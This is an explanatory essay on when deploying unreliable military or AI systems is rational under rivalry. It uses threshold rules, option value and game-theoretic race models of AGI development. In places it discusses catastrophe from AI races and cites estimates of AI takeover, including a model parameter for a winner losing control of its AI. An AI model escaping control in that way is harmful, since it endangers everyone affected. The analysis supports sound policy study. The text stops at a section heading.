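# When deploying a known-unreliable AI system is rational under adversarial pressure

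## Deciding whether to field a system that is known to fail

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use automated systems to watch for missile launches, identify aircraft, sort intercepted messages and propose targets. All of these systems make mistakes, and the officials who field them usually have some idea how often. Sometimes they field them anyway, arguing that an opponent may field a similar system first, or that waiting for a fix would do more harm than the errors. Examples range from Soviet nuclear warning in the early 1980s to AI targeting in the 2026 Iran war. Analysts can use decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, to write out these arguments and check them.

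The officials can field the flawed system now, wait for a better one, or keep the present method, which might be a radar crew, a room of analysts or an older computer program. The present method also makes errors. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) cites a study of clinicians who tried to predict which psychiatric patients would turn violent. They did modestly better than chance with male patients and no better than chance with female ones. A statistical tool with a high error rate could still beat that. Often nobody has measured the present method well, or it varies from place to place. In the 1970s the US Air Force carried 149 metal specimens around 17 bases and asked technicians to find the cracks. Average accuracy ranged from close to chance at some bases to near perfect at others.

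The right comparison for a flawed system is with whatever it would replace, including the errors that alternative makes, because no perfect option is available.

A system's *known failure rate* is the share of cases in which it errs, as estimated by those who decide to field it. This rate combines two kinds of error: a *false alarm*, in which the system reports a threat or target that is not there, and a *miss*, in which it fails to report one that is. The *error-cost ratio* is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. *Human review* means that a person checks the output before anyone acts on it. A *safety threshold* is the level of tested reliability or safeguards that an organization requires before it allows a system into use.

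### When to act on an alarm

Most warning systems work with evidence that comes in degrees, such as the strength of a radar return. Real threats tend to produce stronger evidence than harmless objects do, but the two ranges overlap, so somebody has to pick a cutoff. Lowering it means fewer missed threats but more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with breast cancer screening. A strict cutoff might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of every 100 healthy women, while a lenient one applied to the same images might catch 95 and wrongly flag 50. Neither setting is inherently more accurate, so choosing between them means deciding how bad each error is.

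Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss, and let p be the probability that a given alarm is true. Acting on the alarm risks C_F with probability 1 − p. Ignoring it risks C_M with probability p. Acting is therefore the better choice when pC_M is larger than (1 − p)C_F, which rearranges to

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

Doctors have used this rule for decades. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give Pauker and Kassirer's classic medical version, which is to treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with C_M and H with C_F makes the two formulas identical. Only the ratio B/H matters, and when it is high the threshold can be very low. A doctor may therefore treat for malaria on modest suspicion but want near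 certainty before starting chemotherapy, a contrast drawn in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, makes the same point about banks, which can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

The probability p is easy to misjudge because it depends on the *base rate*, the share of real threats among everything the system examines. Suppose an air defense system watches 100,000 tracks, of which 100 are hostile. It detects 99% of the hostile tracks and raises an alarm on 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones. That produces 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so the system's *precision*, the share of its alarms that are correct, is about 9%.

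An alarm that is wrong ten times out of eleven has about a 9% chance of being right. For the same system, whether the crew should act on the alarm depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the crew should act when the chance is above 1/21, or 4.8%, so they should act on this alarm. If a miss is only 5 times as bad, the threshold is 1/6, or 16.7%, and they should hold fire. The decision changes when a miss is about 10 times as bad as a false alarm.

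Signal detection theory gives the rule in a form useful for setting the cutoff. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived it in 1954. In the version that Swets and colleagues reproduce, the best cutoff is the ratio of harmless to hostile cases multiplied by a ratio of costs and benefits, which here reduces to C_F/C_M. This cutoff is how many times more likely the evidence must be if the track is hostile than if it is harmless. With 999 harmless tracks to each hostile one and C_M 20 times C_F, the evidence must be about 50 times more likely. An alarm from the system above is 99 times more likely (99% against 1%), so it meets the cutoff. If C_M is only 5 times C_F, the cutoff rises to about 200 and the alarm no longer meets it.

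When the event a detector looks for is rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Swets and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration considered a luggage scanner that would catch 95% of plastic explosives and wrongly flag 5% of harmless bags. In normal use, by one estimate, it would have produced 5 million false alarms for every real bomb. A second check, such as human review, can still leave most alarms false. Among company employees with an HIV rate of about 0.3%, a person who tested positive on both a screening test and a confirmatory test had a 13% chance of carrying the virus, based on figures available around 1990.

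False alarms also do damage that a simple C_F may leave out. Cockpit warning devices produced so many false alarms that officials asked whether one true alarm in 20 was enough to keep pilots responding quickly. Yet according to the same review, buyers of those systems commonly specified a high detection rate without mentioning false alarms, so the false alarm rate was not really known.

The alarm rule compares acting on an alarm with ignoring it, but the decision to field the system depends on how it compares with the old method, which would have raised some alarms of its own. If the existing radar crew catches 80 of the 100 hostile tracks and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, about 500, the new system would avoid 19 misses but add roughly 500 false alarms. Fielding it is then worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 26 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is only 20 times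 as bad, fielding the new system would be a mistake, even though a crew that had no other system would be right to act on its alarms.

### When to stop waiting

Now suppose that another year of work would make the system safer. Call the probability of a serious failure d if the organization fields the system now and d′ if it waits, and let D be the cost of that failure. During the wait a rival may deploy first, with probability h, and being second would then cost L. The wait also means going without some benefit b, measured against what the present method delivers. Fielding now has an expected cost of dD. Waiting has an expected cost of d′D + hL + b. It is better to deploy now if

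hL + b > (d − d′)D

The product hL is the *adversarial pressure*, the expected loss from waiting because an opponent may act or deploy first. The right side is the harm that waiting would prevent.

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of serious failure if deployed now and a 4% chance if deployed in a year, and failure would cause a loss of 100. Waiting a year reduces the expected loss from failure by 0.06 × 100 = 6. It also forgoes a benefit of 1, and any further loss from waiting depends on the rival.

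| Chance that the rival deploys first (h) | Loss from being second (L) | Expected cost of the delay (hL + b) | Expected harm prevented by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15 | 5.5 | 6 | Wait |
| 0.3 | 20 | 7 | 6 | Deploy now |
| 0.1 | 20 | 3 | 6 | Wait |

The last two rows describe the same machine, test results and stakes, and differ only in the belief about the rival's plans. When L is 20, the decision changes at h = 0.25, so an analyst who puts the rival's chance at 20% and a colleague who puts it at 30% will give opposite advice. Engineers can estimate d by testing, but h comes from intelligence about a competitor with strong reasons to hide or exaggerate its progress, and is probably the least reliable number in the calculation.

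More elaborate economic models of investment timing give a similar result. *Real Options and Preemption Under Incomplete Information* (Lambrecht and Perraudin, 1999) models firms that do not know their competitors' costs. The best moment to invest can fall anywhere between the point where the project breaks even and the point a monopolist would choose, depending on how much the firm fears that a rival will invest first.

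The inequality compares fielding the system now with fielding it later, and leaves out never fielding it. If dD and d′D both exceed anything the system could deliver, the right choice is to keep the present method, however the inequality comes out. The quantities also need a common baseline. Elkan shows how easily people get this wrong, using the example of a popular set of loan data whose published costs treat a forgone profit and an actual loss as if they started from the same place. The military equivalent would be to count a lost battlefield advantage twice, once in L as the harm of being second and again in b as a benefit forgone, which always biases the comparison toward fielding the system sooner.

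### What waiting is worth

The timing rule includes one benefit of waiting, a lower average failure rate, but omits another. A year of testing might show that the system is not worth fielding at all, and an organization that has waited can still decide not to field it.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced this idea for irreversible decisions, such as developing wild land. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the logic in two periods. A planner who waits learns the true benefits and then picks the better use of the land, so the expected benefit is the average of the best result in each possible case. A planner who decides today has to pick the use that is best on average. Waiting therefore gives an expected benefit at least as large, and the difference is the *option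 value* of waiting, which does not depend on risk aversion.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a numerical business example of the value of waiting. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and from next year the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal odds. At 10% interest, building now has an expected profit of $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. The extra $86 comes entirely from being able to avoid building if the price falls. If the factory cost less than $642, the income lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit of seeing the price first, and the firm should build at once.

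For a weapon or a warning system, the option value of waiting belongs on the right-hand side of the timing rule, added to the harm that waiting prevents. In the second row of the table, early deployment came out ahead by 7 to 6, so any option value above 1 reverses the result. The option value is larger when the organization can undo less of what the system does. An army can withdraw a faulty targeting program after the first bad week, which preserves part of the option, but it can't undo the deaths the program has already caused. A nuclear launch made on a false warning can't be undone at all.

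Fisher stresses that postponement is valuable only because the decision-maker learns something by waiting. That condition may not hold in wartime. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. But some faults of a military system show up only in combat. If another year in the laboratory would reveal little about them, the option to wait is worth correspondingly little.

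A limited trial is sometimes a useful alternative to both full deployment and waiting. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the investor Tewari (2026) models a firm that can deploy an AI system, pilot it or wait. The pilot costs money and earns nothing directly, but it builds know-how and leaves the firm free to abandon the project. Piloting is better than waiting when the expected value of that know-how exceeds the pilot's cost. Tewari also finds that faster progress in AI can be a reason to delay full deployment if a system installed today would capture only a small part of later improvements. An army could run a similar pilot by having a new system process live data while crews continue to act only on the old system's output.

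Tewari's model deliberately excludes competitors, which limits how far it carries over. Pindyck notes that irreversibility matters less as delay becomes more costly, and gives the example of a market with room for only one firm and a competitor about to enter. According to Grenadier (2002), competition "drastically erodes" the value of the option to wait. However, Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, describes two firms with rival research projects and finds one equilibrium, a stable pair of strategies, in which both wait longer than a single firm would. The existence of a rival therefore does not by itself show that waiting has lost its value.

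### Failure rates on the test range and in the field

Both rules need a failure rate, and the one available usually comes from tests. Swets and colleagues warn that a statistical prediction rule loses accuracy on cases that differ substantially from those used to build it. In their example, manufacturers of HIV blood tests had set the cutoffs for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood. The cutoffs stayed the same when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people, even though infection rates ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000 across the groups tested. Even if the consequences of errors were the same for every group, the best cutoff should have ranged from about 3,000 to nearly 1, in the likelihood terms used above.

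Some changes of setting are easy to correct for. If war breaks out and the share of hostile tracks rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the air defense system from the earlier example now catches 990 of 1,000 hostile tracks and raises 990 false alarms. Its precision rises from 9% to 50% with no change to the software. Elkan proved a general formula for updating probabilities when the base rate changes. The proof assumes that nothing else has changed, so hostile and harmless cases each still look as they did before.

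An enemy will try to break that assumption. It can make its aircraft resemble airliners, which produces misses, or send up cheap decoys, which produce false alarms. If decoys raised the false alarm rate from 1% to 5% and the base rate stayed the same, precision would drop below 2%, and acting on an alarm would be wrong even if a miss were 20 times as bad as a false alarm. An average failure rate from testing is a poor guide to how the system will perform once an opponent has had time to study it, because a test range samples conditions more or less at random, while an opponent looks for the worst ones and repeats them.

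Higher failure rates in the field can weaken the case for early deployment. If field conditions doubled both failure probabilities in the timing example, to 20% now and 8% after a year, the harm prevented by waiting would rise from 6 to 12, and waiting would be the better choice in every row of the table. If the enemy's tricks instead added the same amount to both probabilities, the gap between them would stay at 6 percentage points and the best time to deploy would not change. Keeping the present method would look better than before, however, provided that the same tricks did not fool it too.

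### Losses that fall on someone else

So far D has stood for all the damage a failure causes. That damage can include *shared harm*, which falls on the rival or on third parties as well as the deployer. A government or an army may count only the part it will bear itself.

Leaving out the harm to other people can change the decision. In the first row of the table, waiting prevented a loss of 6 and caused a loss of 5.5, so waiting was right. If half of the damage from a failure would fall on other people and the deployer ignores that half, the loss prevented by waiting shrinks to 3 and deploying now looks clearly better. The same omission can change the result of the alarm rule. Suppose a miss does 5 times as much harm as a false alarm, so the crew should not act at 9% precision. The main victims of a false alarm may be the passengers of a misidentified aircraft. If the decision-makers count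 only a quarter of the harm from a false alarm, they will calculate a ratio of 20 and open fire, even if they make no other mistake in their reasoning.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across all kinds of thinking), where a failure by either would inflict a loss of D on each. Their combined loss would be 2D, but each player fully weighs its own loss and ignores the other's, so both deploy too early. Tan adds that the fear of coming second reduces the value of waiting, and that waiting offers little protection when the rival's failure would do the same damage. On this view, the prospect of a shared disaster may not deter a player from deploying, because it expects to suffer the disaster whichever side causes it.

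The timing rule treats the rival's move, represented by h, as given, and much depends on that assumption. In practice the rival is estimating its own h. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that when the risk of disaster is high enough, each side prefers to stop only if the other stops too, so the decision also depends on trust in the rival.

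## What changes when a rival faces the same choice

When a rival is also deciding whether to deploy, each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory studies such choices, and even a small game shows how much the rival's reasoning can matter.

### A game with four outcomes

Two rivals each have an immature version of the same technology and must choose at the same time whether to deploy it or wait. Each deployment adds a probability d of a disaster in which each side loses D. A side that deploys alone gains g, and its rival loses L. If both deploy, neither gains an advantage, and if both wait, nothing changes. Side A's payoffs are below, and side B's are symmetric.

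| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0 | −L − dD |
| A deploys | g − dD | −2dD |

Adding the two probabilities slightly overstates the danger, since two independent 5% risks combine to 9.75% rather than 10%, but the difference is too small to matter here.

If B waits, A does better by deploying when g is larger than dD. If B deploys, A already faces an expected loss of dD from B's system. Deploying as well adds another dD but avoids the loss L, so A should deploy when L is larger than dD.

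Suppose that D is 100, g is 8 and L is 10, so losing hurts a little more than winning helps. If d is above 10%, waiting *dominates*, meaning that it is better whatever the rival does, so both sides wait. If d is below 8%, deploying dominates, so both sides deploy and each ends up with −2dD, although both would have had 0 if they had waited. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. If d is between 8% and 10%, each side wants to do whatever the other does, so both waiting and both deploying are equilibria. This is a *coordination game* of a kind often called a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

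If g is larger than L, each side in the middle range instead wants to do the opposite of its rival, so one deploys while the other waits.

At d = 12%, both sides wait and each gets 0. If engineers improve the technology and cut d to 5%, deploying alone is worth 8 − 5 = 3. A side that waits while its rival deploys gets −15, but if it deploys too, it gets −10. Both sides therefore deploy, and each gets −10. The technology is less than half as dangerous as before, but the chance of a disaster has risen from zero to about 10%, even though both sides reasoned correctly.

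In this game, only a perfectly safe technology would bring the payoffs back to 0, because neither side benefits when both have it. That assumption is often too pessimistic. If each side got a benefit of 4 even when both deployed, both deploying would be better than both waiting once d fell below 2%.

The same payoffs show what happens to a side that is unsure of its rival. If it puts the chance that the rival deploys at h, it should deploy when

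(1 − h)g + hL > dD

At d = 9%, the two sides of this inequality are equal when h is one half. A government should therefore deploy if it thinks its rival is slightly more likely than not to deploy. If both governments think this, both should deploy, and each will then have predicted the other's choice correctly.

### When a second deployment adds no risk

The game assumes that two deployments are twice as dangerous as one. Suppose instead that the first deployment brings all of the risk and a second adds none. If both sides deploy, each loses dD. A side that waits while its rival deploys loses L + dD, which is always worse, so deploying is the best reply to a rival that deploys, however large D is.

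The size of the disaster still matters to a side that is unsure what its rival will do. At d = 12%, waiting remains the best reply to a waiting rival, because dD is 12 and g is only 8. A side should deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than about 29% likely to deploy. If D were 1,000 instead of 100, that threshold would be about 92%. A bigger disaster makes restraint easier to sustain, but it gives a side no reason to wait if it is certain its rival will deploy.

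Much of the disagreement among published models of technology races comes from this one assumption about the second deployment.

### The first race models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that later researchers built on. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team randomly receives a level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to all. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e. Here e is the *enmity* between teams, which is how bad each team thinks a rival's success would be, on a scale where a disaster counts as 1.

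Two teams with enmity 1 face a 50% risk of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 1 and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With five teams, the risk rises to 80%. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and cuts it to 60% for five.

The teams in this model can't wait. They choose only how much safety to give up, and only the winner's choice affects the risk.

### A race in which both sides can wait

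*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, added the option of waiting. In its model, two states compete over a series of rounds to be the first to deploy a technology successfully. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and can see the other's level. At the end of each round, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level.

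In every round, each state chooses how capable a version to deploy, from level 0 (waiting) up to its own knowledge level. A state that deploys the most capable version it can build runs the *full implementation risk* of causing a disaster. A state at level 2 can instead deploy a level 1 version, which it understands better, and run the smaller *partial implementation risk*. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster.

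A deployment can also fail harmlessly, which is less likely with more capable versions. If both states deploy, the one with the more capable version goes first, and chance decides the order if the versions are equal. The first state wins, causes a disaster or fails harmlessly. If it fails harmlessly, the other state's deployment follows, and if that also fails harmlessly, the race continues.

A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, where e is the enmity between the two states. A disaster gives both states −1. Because e is always less than 1, both would rather lose than share a disaster. A race that never ends gives each state a payoff between −e and 0. Stafford and colleagues look for equilibria in which each state's choice depends only on the current knowledge levels. When there are several, they report the one with the least risk, so their results apply to rivals who have managed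 to coordinate on the safest equilibrium.

### How a safer technology can make a race more dangerous

In Stafford and colleagues' main example, the leader starts at level 2, the laggard at level 1, and enmity is a fairly low 0.3. The partial implementation risk is 5%. A level 1 version fails harmlessly half the time and a level 2 version 5% of the time, and each state has a 25% chance per round of learning more. They then vary the full implementation risk and find that behavior changes abruptly at about 17% and again at about 20%. The overall risks in the last column below come from applying the model's rules to these settings.

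| Full implementation risk | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 17% | Deploys its most capable version | Deploys its most capable version | Deploy their most capable versions | About 18% |
| 17% to 20% | Deploys the safer version | Waits | Deploy their most capable versions | 9% to 10% |
| Above 20% | Waits | Waits | Deploy the safer versions | About 4% |

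Read from the bottom up, the table shows that making the technology safer can raise the overall risk. If engineers cut the full implementation risk from 22% to 16%, the overall chance of disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%, because both states stop holding back. Even a cut to 5%, the lowest value these settings allow, would leave the overall risk slightly over 5%, higher than the original 4% or so.

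This is *risk compensation*, taking more risk because a technology has become safer. It works much as it did in the two-by-two game, but the longer race adds another effect. When the full implementation risk is above 20%, the leader waits even though the safer version is no more dangerous than before. It expects both states to be cautious if the laggard catches up, so it has less to fear from a tie.

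Stafford and colleagues prove the result for races that are already tied, if the partial implementation risk is low and the less capable version works moderately well. For races with a leader and a laggard, they rely on numerical calculations over a wide range of settings. The exact percentages apply only to the example, since no government knows its risk of causing a disaster to within a few percentage points, and real decisions would probably change less abruptly than in the example. The direction of the effect could still carry over to rivals who are holding back because a technology is too dangerous.

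The 2022 paper gives fully autonomous weapons as an example of such restraint. It says the major military powers had held off from fielding them for fear of terrible mistakes, and that partial advances in safety might persuade governments to deploy them while substantial risks remained. It suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the improvement is large, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

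That advice applies less to bitter enemies. When Stafford and colleagues raise enmity to 0.6, the states keep deploying their most capable versions until the risk reaches about 30%, instead of 17%, by the same calculation as before. Rivals who would deploy anyway don't become less cautious when safety improves, so the improvement only makes a disaster less likely. Safety research is therefore more likely to backfire between moderately hostile rivals than between extremely hostile ones. Reducing enmity never raises the risk in this model.

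### When a laggard gambles

In this model, whether a race is most dangerous when the two sides are level depends on how hostile they are and on what the side that is behind can do with the technology it already has.

A laggard at level 1 has only one version to deploy, and deploying it carries the full implementation risk. If the laggard catches up, it can deploy an equally capable version at the much smaller partial risk. Catching up therefore makes a laggard safer if it was determined to act anyway, but more dangerous if it would otherwise have waited, because it now has a version it is willing to use.

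For Stafford and colleagues, whether the laggard gambles depends on enmity multiplied by low-tech performance, which is the chance that a level 1 version has some decisive effect. If the product is above a certain threshold, the laggard gambles, and a close race is safer than one with a clear leader. Below the threshold, the laggard waits, and the close race is riskier. If the product is no more than twice the partial implementation risk, both sides wait until one of them has mastered the technology, and there is no risk. With a partial implementation risk of 1% and a level 1 version that has a decisive effect half the time, this requires enmity of 0.04 or less.

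The proof requires low partial risk, intermediate full risk and progress that is either slow or fast enough. Numerical tests suggest that a close race is at least as safe over a wider range of conditions when enmity and low-tech performance are both high.

A laggard that gambles can also make the leader more reckless, since the leader may deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. That motive disappears if a disaster harms only the state that causes it. But Stafford and colleagues find that both of their main results still hold in that case, because the fear of losing is enough to make states cut corners. The results also hold with more than two states. With three, the safest arrangement at intermediate levels of enmity and low-tech performance can be two leaders and one laggard.

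These results suggest that an outside power could reduce the danger by helping a reckless laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. The authors warn against using the model this way, since partial help could turn a harmless laggard into a capable one. They think reducing enmity or discouraging both sides from deploying may work better. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between the two sides.

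### What the rivals know about each other

The states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* always know who is ahead. Real rivals often don't, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, examine what difference this makes. They keep the basic design of the 2013 model, with two states that trade safety for speed, but they let luck affect who wins. Each state's performance k is its capability minus its safety, and state 1 wins with probability

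e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the *decisiveness* of the race. The outcome is mostly luck when m is low, but a small lead almost guarantees victory when m is high. If one of two equally capable states cuts its safety level by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 52% at m = 1, and to 73% at m = 10. Cutting safety is more tempting when it adds more to the chance of winning, so decisive races are usually more dangerous.

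Two states may compete less hard if they learn that they are far apart in capability, but they may cut safety drastically if they learn that they are nearly level. In the extreme case where any lead guarantees victory and both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At enmity 0.9, a leader that is ahead by 0.9 chooses complete safety, while one that is ahead by 0.3 accepts a 67% chance of disaster.

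In one simulation with enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and less safe when m is above 6. They also prove that states that know nothing about capabilities, even their own, run no more risk than states that know only their own.

They then consider races in which both states run dangerous tests, so the loser's safety matters too. This makes both states less careful. When winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows any capabilities, each state's safety level falls to 55% of what it would otherwise be, unless safety was already at its maximum. In the two-by-two game, the risk added by a second deployment was a reason to hold back, but here the states can't stay out of the race. They share responsibility for a single overall level of safety, so each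 gets only part of the benefit of its own care.

The historical examples from Emery-Xu and colleagues are suggestive at best. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building more missiles. By 1961, when it learned that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States had behaved like a capable and frightened laggard while it was in the lead. This fits the theory, but a large missile force differs from an immature technology that might fail.

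The atomic bomb is a closer match. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. As the estimates narrowed, the race became more decisive, secrecy increased and the United States spent heavily. It went ahead with the first test in 1945 even though some physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. But the war alone could explain much of the secrecy and spending, and fear of a German bomb can't explain all the risks the project took. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, who noted that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

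### When the disaster cancels out

In all of these models, the prospect of disaster gives each side some reason for care. Tan argues that in some races it gives none. Let V be the value of winning, π the probability that the deployed system is safe and I the cost of deploying it. In a race where the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The payoffs from leading and following both include the expected loss from the disaster, (1 − π)D. Subtracting the second payoff from the first leaves πV − I, so leading is better whenever V is larger than I/π, however large D is.

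Suppose a system has a 90% chance of being safe, costs 10 to deploy and would do 1,000 worth of damage to each side if it failed. The race to deploy starts once the prize is worth about 11, but deploying has a positive expected value for the leader only above about 122. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region" because rational players deploy there even though they expect to lose by it. Doubling the damage raises the upper limit to about 233 but leaves the lower one at 11, so a worse disaster widens the region without delaying deployment.

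The models give different results on deterrence because they make different assumptions about whether one side's restraint lowers the chance of disaster. Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy first, so somebody deploys in both cases and the chance of disaster is the same. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a state that waits removes the risk its own deployment would have added, and the rival may wait too, so the size of the disaster affects what each side does.

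In the two-by-two game, Tan compares deploying alone, worth g − dD, with waiting while the rival deploys, worth −L − dD. Tan leaves out the outcome in which both wait, arguing that the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. That amounts to setting h close to 1. But the earlier example showed that a player with real doubts about its rival's intentions has more reason to wait when the disaster is bigger, even if a second deployment would add no risk.

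Tan contrasts this kind of race with a nuclear standoff. A country that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive as long as its rival also holds back, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. But holding back a dangerous AI doesn't protect a country whose rival is about to deploy one.

The argument changes again when each side thinks its own system is safer than the rival's. Going first then has an extra benefit, equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". If a player thinks its own system is 90% safe and the rival's 85%, and D is 1,000, the premium is 50. That is five times the cost of deployment in the example above, and it grows with D, so the players who worry most about a disaster have the strongest reason to hurry. If both sides claim the premium, at least one of them is wrong.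 By the same formula, a player who thinks the rival's system is safer has a reason to hold back.

Tan proposes two remedies that change the payoffs. The first is a financial penalty that falls only on a side that deploys without a safety certificate, so the cost no longer cancels out. The penalty would have to be 2D to match the full social cost. Nobody could pay that if the disaster were global, but a smaller penalty would still help. The second remedy is to share the prize. In the two-by-two game, for example, both sides deployed when d was 5%, g was 8 and L was 10. If a treaty made a sole deployer hand over 6 to the other side, g would fall to 2 and L to 4. Both are less than dD, which is 5, so both sides would wait. This would work only if the winner could not ignore the treaty after winning.

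### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who argue that no competitor can safely slow down often describe the race to build advanced AI as a prisoner's dilemma. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that this holds only under certain conditions. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Reaching artificial general intelligence first is worth A, and reaching it second is worth B. A country at the baseline pace has a chance x, less than one half, of beating an accelerating rival. If either country accelerates, both lose c.

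The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than c. If first place is worth 100 (A), second place is worth 20 (B) and a cautious country has a one in four chance of beating an accelerating rival (x), the left side is 20. When c is below 20, both countries accelerate whatever they expect of each other. Above 20, the race becomes a coordination game, and a cautious pace is stable as long as each country trusts the other to keep to it.

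Even then, accelerating remains the best reply to an accelerating rival, because one accelerating country already creates the full risk. The situation matches the two-by-two game in which a second deployment adds no risk. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations and note that the game would change if a second accelerating country made a catastrophe more likely.

They also consider a race that lasts many rounds. If the technology is unlikely to arrive in any given round and both countries do better with steady progress than with mutual acceleration, they can keep each other cautious by threatening to accelerate permanently after any breach. This requires each to be able to detect what the other is doing. Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repetition in a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. He starts from a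 prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which both choose sabotage, and finds that repeated play, powerful new weapons and the possibility of preemptive strikes all make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds accumulating risks that threaten both countries.

A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, makes the case against the popular description more directly. It assumes that winning is as good as losing is bad, and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If winning is worth W, a disaster costs D and the winner loses control of its AI with probability q, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only when

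q < W / (W + D)

Above that point the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if it is sure the other will. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that point is a 10% chance of disaster. The chief executives Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of an AI takeover at 10% or more, so on those assumptions they should regard an agreement to pause as possible.

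How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect the crossover, because a country loses only if its rival builds, and in that case building is already its best reply. Fear of losing can still make a pause fail by making each side less willing to rely on the other, which is why the essay treats verification as the hard part. If officials on both sides believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma, each will expect the other to build, and that expectation is enough to make both build even if they are actually in a stag hunt.

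A commenter on the essay considers the case where the loser's AI can also cause a disaster. Pausing can then become the only equilibrium, as waiting did in the two-by-two game when d was above 10%.

| Model | Does a second deployment add risk? | Best reply if the rival holds back | Best reply if the rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford and colleagues | Yes, unless the first has already ended the race | Depends on risk, enmity and who is ahead | A laggard waits unless enmity and low-tech performance are high enough |
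| Abraham and colleagues | No | Hold back if the shared cost exceeds the gain from speed | Accelerate |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | No | Pause if the risk is above the crossover | Build |
| Tan | No | Left out, because the rival is expected to deploy | Deploy first if the prize is worth the cost |

The assumption that a second deployment adds no risk fits most military systems poorly. It suits a technology so powerful that the first system to work, or to go wrong, determines the outcome for everyone. Stafford and colleagues note that both American and Soviet early-warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks during the Cold War. Each system could raise its own false alarms, so a country that declined to rely on an unreliable one would have removed one source of danger even if its rival kept using another.

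Targeting systems also make separate mistakes, but the people harmed are often civilians from neither country. If a government ignores that harm, deploying can be its dominant strategy even when the system fails often and each new deployment makes the harm worse.

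## How people and AI models behave in race experiments

The race models describe players who work out their best choice and act on it. To see what people do, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people race each other for money. Neither main prediction they registered before collecting data held up. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to gamble did not predict how they played. The claim in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses that the researchers turned to after those results.

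### The rules of the race

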